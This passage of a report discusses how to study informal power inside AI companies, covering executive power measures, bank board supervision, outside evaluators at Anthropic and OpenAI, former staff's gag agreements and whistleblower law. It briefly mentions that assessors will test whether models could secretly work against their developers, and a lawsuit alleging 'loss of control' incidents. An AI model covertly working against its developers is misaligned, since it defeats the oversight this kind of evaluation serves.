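| Ownership | Shares and ties to the founders | Own shares, family's shares, being a founder or a founder's relative |
| Expert | Knowledge the company needs | Relevant experience, number of fields worked in, number of positions held |
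| Prestige | Standing outside the company | Seats on company and nonprofit boards, quality of those companies, elite education |

Finkelstein checked these measures against managers' ratings of one another's power. The two broadly agreed, which suggests that public records contain information about who holds power. But the match was too loose to justify using the measures to rank two particular executives.

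*Top Management Team Power in China* (2019) supports a similar view. It proposed a different measure for listed Chinese companies and found that it correlated with Finkelstein's four dimensions. A simpler measure based on executives' pay did no better. However, agreement between two sets of public records is weaker evidence than agreement with managers' own reports, because both sets may miss the same things.

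*Top Management Team Heterogeneity* reports an eight-year field study of the top teams at a global financial company. Researchers often use managers' ages, careers and years of service to estimate how much a team's members differ in their thinking. The study found that the distribution of power distorted all of these estimates. A varied team may make narrow decisions if one member's opinion is the only one that counts.

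Finkelstein's measures have further limits when applied to AI companies. Anthropic's founders have equal votes and nearly equal stakes, so you can't tell from ownership which of them the others follow. In 2023, Altman said he had no financial stake in OpenAI, but he still won his dispute with the board. None of the measures covers how many employees would leave with an executive.

### Watching a board at work

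The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, has gone further than most regulators in studying behavior directly. After the 2008 financial crisis it hired organizational psychologists to examine how the leaders of banks, insurers and pension funds made decisions. It described the work in *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015).

The examiners read minutes and other internal documents, surveyed people at the institution, and interviewed directors and executives individually. They also sat in on board meetings and noted who spoke, who challenged whom, how the chair handled disagreement, and whether discussion changed anybody's mind. They compared the results from each method before presenting their conclusions to the board. If directors said in interviews that they welcomed criticism but nobody criticized anything in the meeting, the examiners could ask about the discrepancy.

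They found chief executives who dominated their colleagues and boards that avoided open disagreement. A bank can have problems like these even when its committees and procedures satisfy every formal rule, so an inspector who checked only the rules would miss them.

The most obvious criticism is that people behave differently when a regulator is in the room, and a dominant chief executive can invite objections while being observed. The interviews help because colleagues can describe an ordinary meeting, but they also know that their regulator is listening. The examiners' judgments are partly subjective, since there is no agreement on how much a healthy board should argue. The Group of Thirty, a body of senior bankers, officials and economists, argued in 2015 that a bank's board and managers are mainly responsible for its culture, and that supervisors can't determine it. The central bank also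 tended to examine institutions where it saw a risk, so its findings don't show how common these problems are.

Much of the method would work at an AI company. Before a meeting about releasing a model, an observer could privately ask each participant what they would do, then compare their answers with the decision. If the group adopted the chief executive's position in nine out of ten meetings where it started as the minority view, that would be good evidence of influence. The observer would still have to find out whether the chief executive had better arguments or the others gave in.

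Other parts would need changing. A bank can't refuse to admit its regulator, whereas AI companies choose whom to let in. Many of the decisions that shape a model are also made in chat messages and small technical meetings, long before directors hear about them, so an observer who watched only the board would miss most of them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. The two companies have since carried them out very differently.

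Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describe the terms. OpenAI announced four "embedded assessors" in November: the AI research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms vary, and Apollo has published the most detail. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* summarizes Apollo's access, and Mowshowitz quotes terms for all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

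| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, under an ongoing commitment | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks at first |
| Access | Office space, company computers and about the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, data and records for an agreed topic |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Apollo: material OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
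| Talking to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, apart from the material above | Apollo: employees OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule may do little harm to a study of how a model behaves, because Apollo can test the model, but it would badly weaken a study of informal influence, where an employee's account is often the only evidence.

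Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, states that if an employee without approval contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which would be among the best evidence of who consults whom. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

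### Whether they may study who decides

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can "follow the decisions that govern how those models are built and deployed", speak directly to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. METR may publish its findings on the company's practices as well as its models. If it found that the Responsible Scaling Officer never disagreed with the chief executive, it could apparently report that.

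OpenAI's assessors mostly study models and the tests used on them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, Goodfire will analyze models during training, METR will look at alignment and monitoring, and Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Mowshowitz objects that none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The closest thing to such a check is a second Transluce study, planned for early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

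Redactions should matter less for this subject than for technical research, because the name of the person who approved a launch won't help a rival train a better model. But METR can't see legally privileged information, and a company's lawyers often advise on the decisions where power matters most, such as dismissing an executive or overriding the trust. NDTV's description of METR's access also doesn't mention attending board meetings.

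Anthropic has already heavily redacted one outside review. Before the embedded arrangement began, it let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on the work, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

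Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the danger, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is reasonable, but he was defending secrecy at a company he helps to control.

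METR's independence is also in dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it works from a research center shared with some of them. METR also assesses OpenAI, and Mother Jones notes that METR's Ajeya Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation. If Cotra were a company director, a stock exchange would ask about a tie like that.

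These ties don't make METR's findings false, and its openness about them and the redactions counts in its favor. The larger weakness is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. Unlike a bank supervisor, who can rely on the law when a bank objects, an evaluator who upsets an AI company may not be invited back. Anthropic also pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

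### What current and former staff may say

A researcher who interviews former employees needs to know what they have signed. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed were barred from mentioning that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to give up shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

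Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the threat. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. His signature proves that he had the chance to know about the clause, but he may not have read it. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said that Anthropic was removing the clauses and would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

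Silence from people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore no evidence that they were content. Silence since then is slightly better evidence, though former employees may still hold shares, have confidentiality obligations to the company or want to work with their old colleagues again.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at companies developing the most advanced models. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with the authority to investigate.

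Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. Directors could then be better informed without relying on the chief executive, although a report could take up to three months to reach them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no similar section on whistleblowers. Employees there rely on the state's general whistleblower law, Section 740 of the Labor Law, which also covers former employees and independent contractors. It protects people who tell a supervisor or public body about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must normally try to notify the employer before going to a public body.

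None of this gives much protection to someone who wants to explain how a company really works. It is legal for a chief executive's friend to have more influence than the safety team, and neither state's law protects disclosures to journalists, private researchers or outside evaluators such as METR. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026, apparently over how they had shared information during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two groups investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Whether or not OpenAI had good grounds, its remaining employees have a reason to be careful about what they tell assessors.

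### How each kind of source can mislead

People who leave a company can speak more freely, but they may be angry, and their knowledge starts to go out of date when they leave. It helps to compare their accounts with those of people who stayed. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed and leads a safety team there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Resentment can't easily explain why both were so worried. But their agreement about the danger isn't evidence of who sets Anthropic's priorities.

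Leaked documents are often genuine, but someone chose which ones to leak. Amodei's 2025 memo about raising money from Gulf states is good evidence of what he told staff, but it doesn't show who had argued against the idea or whether he had already decided when he wrote it.

Journalists can protect sources who would never speak publicly, and they usually ask the company for its side, but readers can't judge the motives of unnamed sources. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and an unnamed person then told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open in the talks. That person could have been defending Anthropic or the evaluators' negotiating skills. News reports also go out of date quickly. The Information's organization chart of Anthropic, "The People With Power at AI Pioneer Anthropic", still shows the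 trust with one of five board seats.

Official statements are usually accurate about what a company has formally decided, but they tend to leave out the arguments that led to the decision. A prospectus is more trustworthy than a blog post, but lawyers write it to limit the company's liability and have little reason to describe how the founders settle disagreements.

Testimony is useful evidence because witnesses face penalties for lying and questions from the other side, as Altman and Murati did in Musk's lawsuit. But lawyers choose their questions to win the case, and witnesses may be recalling years-old events. A lawsuit's initial claims are much weaker evidence. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. These are accusations until the state produces its evidence, which could include internal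 messages about who made which decision.

### Checking one claim

A sensible rule is to accept a claim about informal influence only if two independent sources with different interests support it. At least one should be a record made at the time or a person whose interests the claim harms. Several people repeating the same story count as one source. Breaking the claim into parts also helps, because the evidence is seldom equally good for all of them.

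Korbak wrote that Altman's promise of "employee-like access" was an "awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". If he is right, either someone at OpenAI was able to scale back a public commitment by its chief executive, or Altman abandoned it himself without announcing it.

The promise is easy to confirm, because Altman made it publicly on 12 September. The evidence also supports the claim that the November terms fall short of it. All three fired researchers said so, but they had worked on the same investigation and lost their jobs in the same dispute, so they count as roughly one source. Apollo's account is better support, because Apollo wants to keep working with OpenAI and calls the project an ambitious first step, yet its own terms limit it to approved employees and agreed topics. OpenAI hasn't claimed that this equals an employee's access, and replied that no standards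 exist yet.

There is weaker evidence that OpenAI wants to abandon the promise for good. Another of the fired researchers, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week he saw outside assessors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's commitment, and nobody had a good answer. His account of the talks is first-hand, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI's leaders intended. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the relationships, but it has an obvious interest in saying so. The terms of the next round of assessments will be better evidence than either statement.

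None of these sources identifies who narrowed the access. It could have been a lawyer worried about trade secrets, a security team worried about leaks, or Altman. To find out, a researcher would ask the assessors' negotiators which requests OpenAI refused and whom its negotiators had to consult before each answer, then separately ask OpenAI's negotiators the same questions. Early drafts of the agreements, with dates and comments, would show when the access shrank and who asked for the change.
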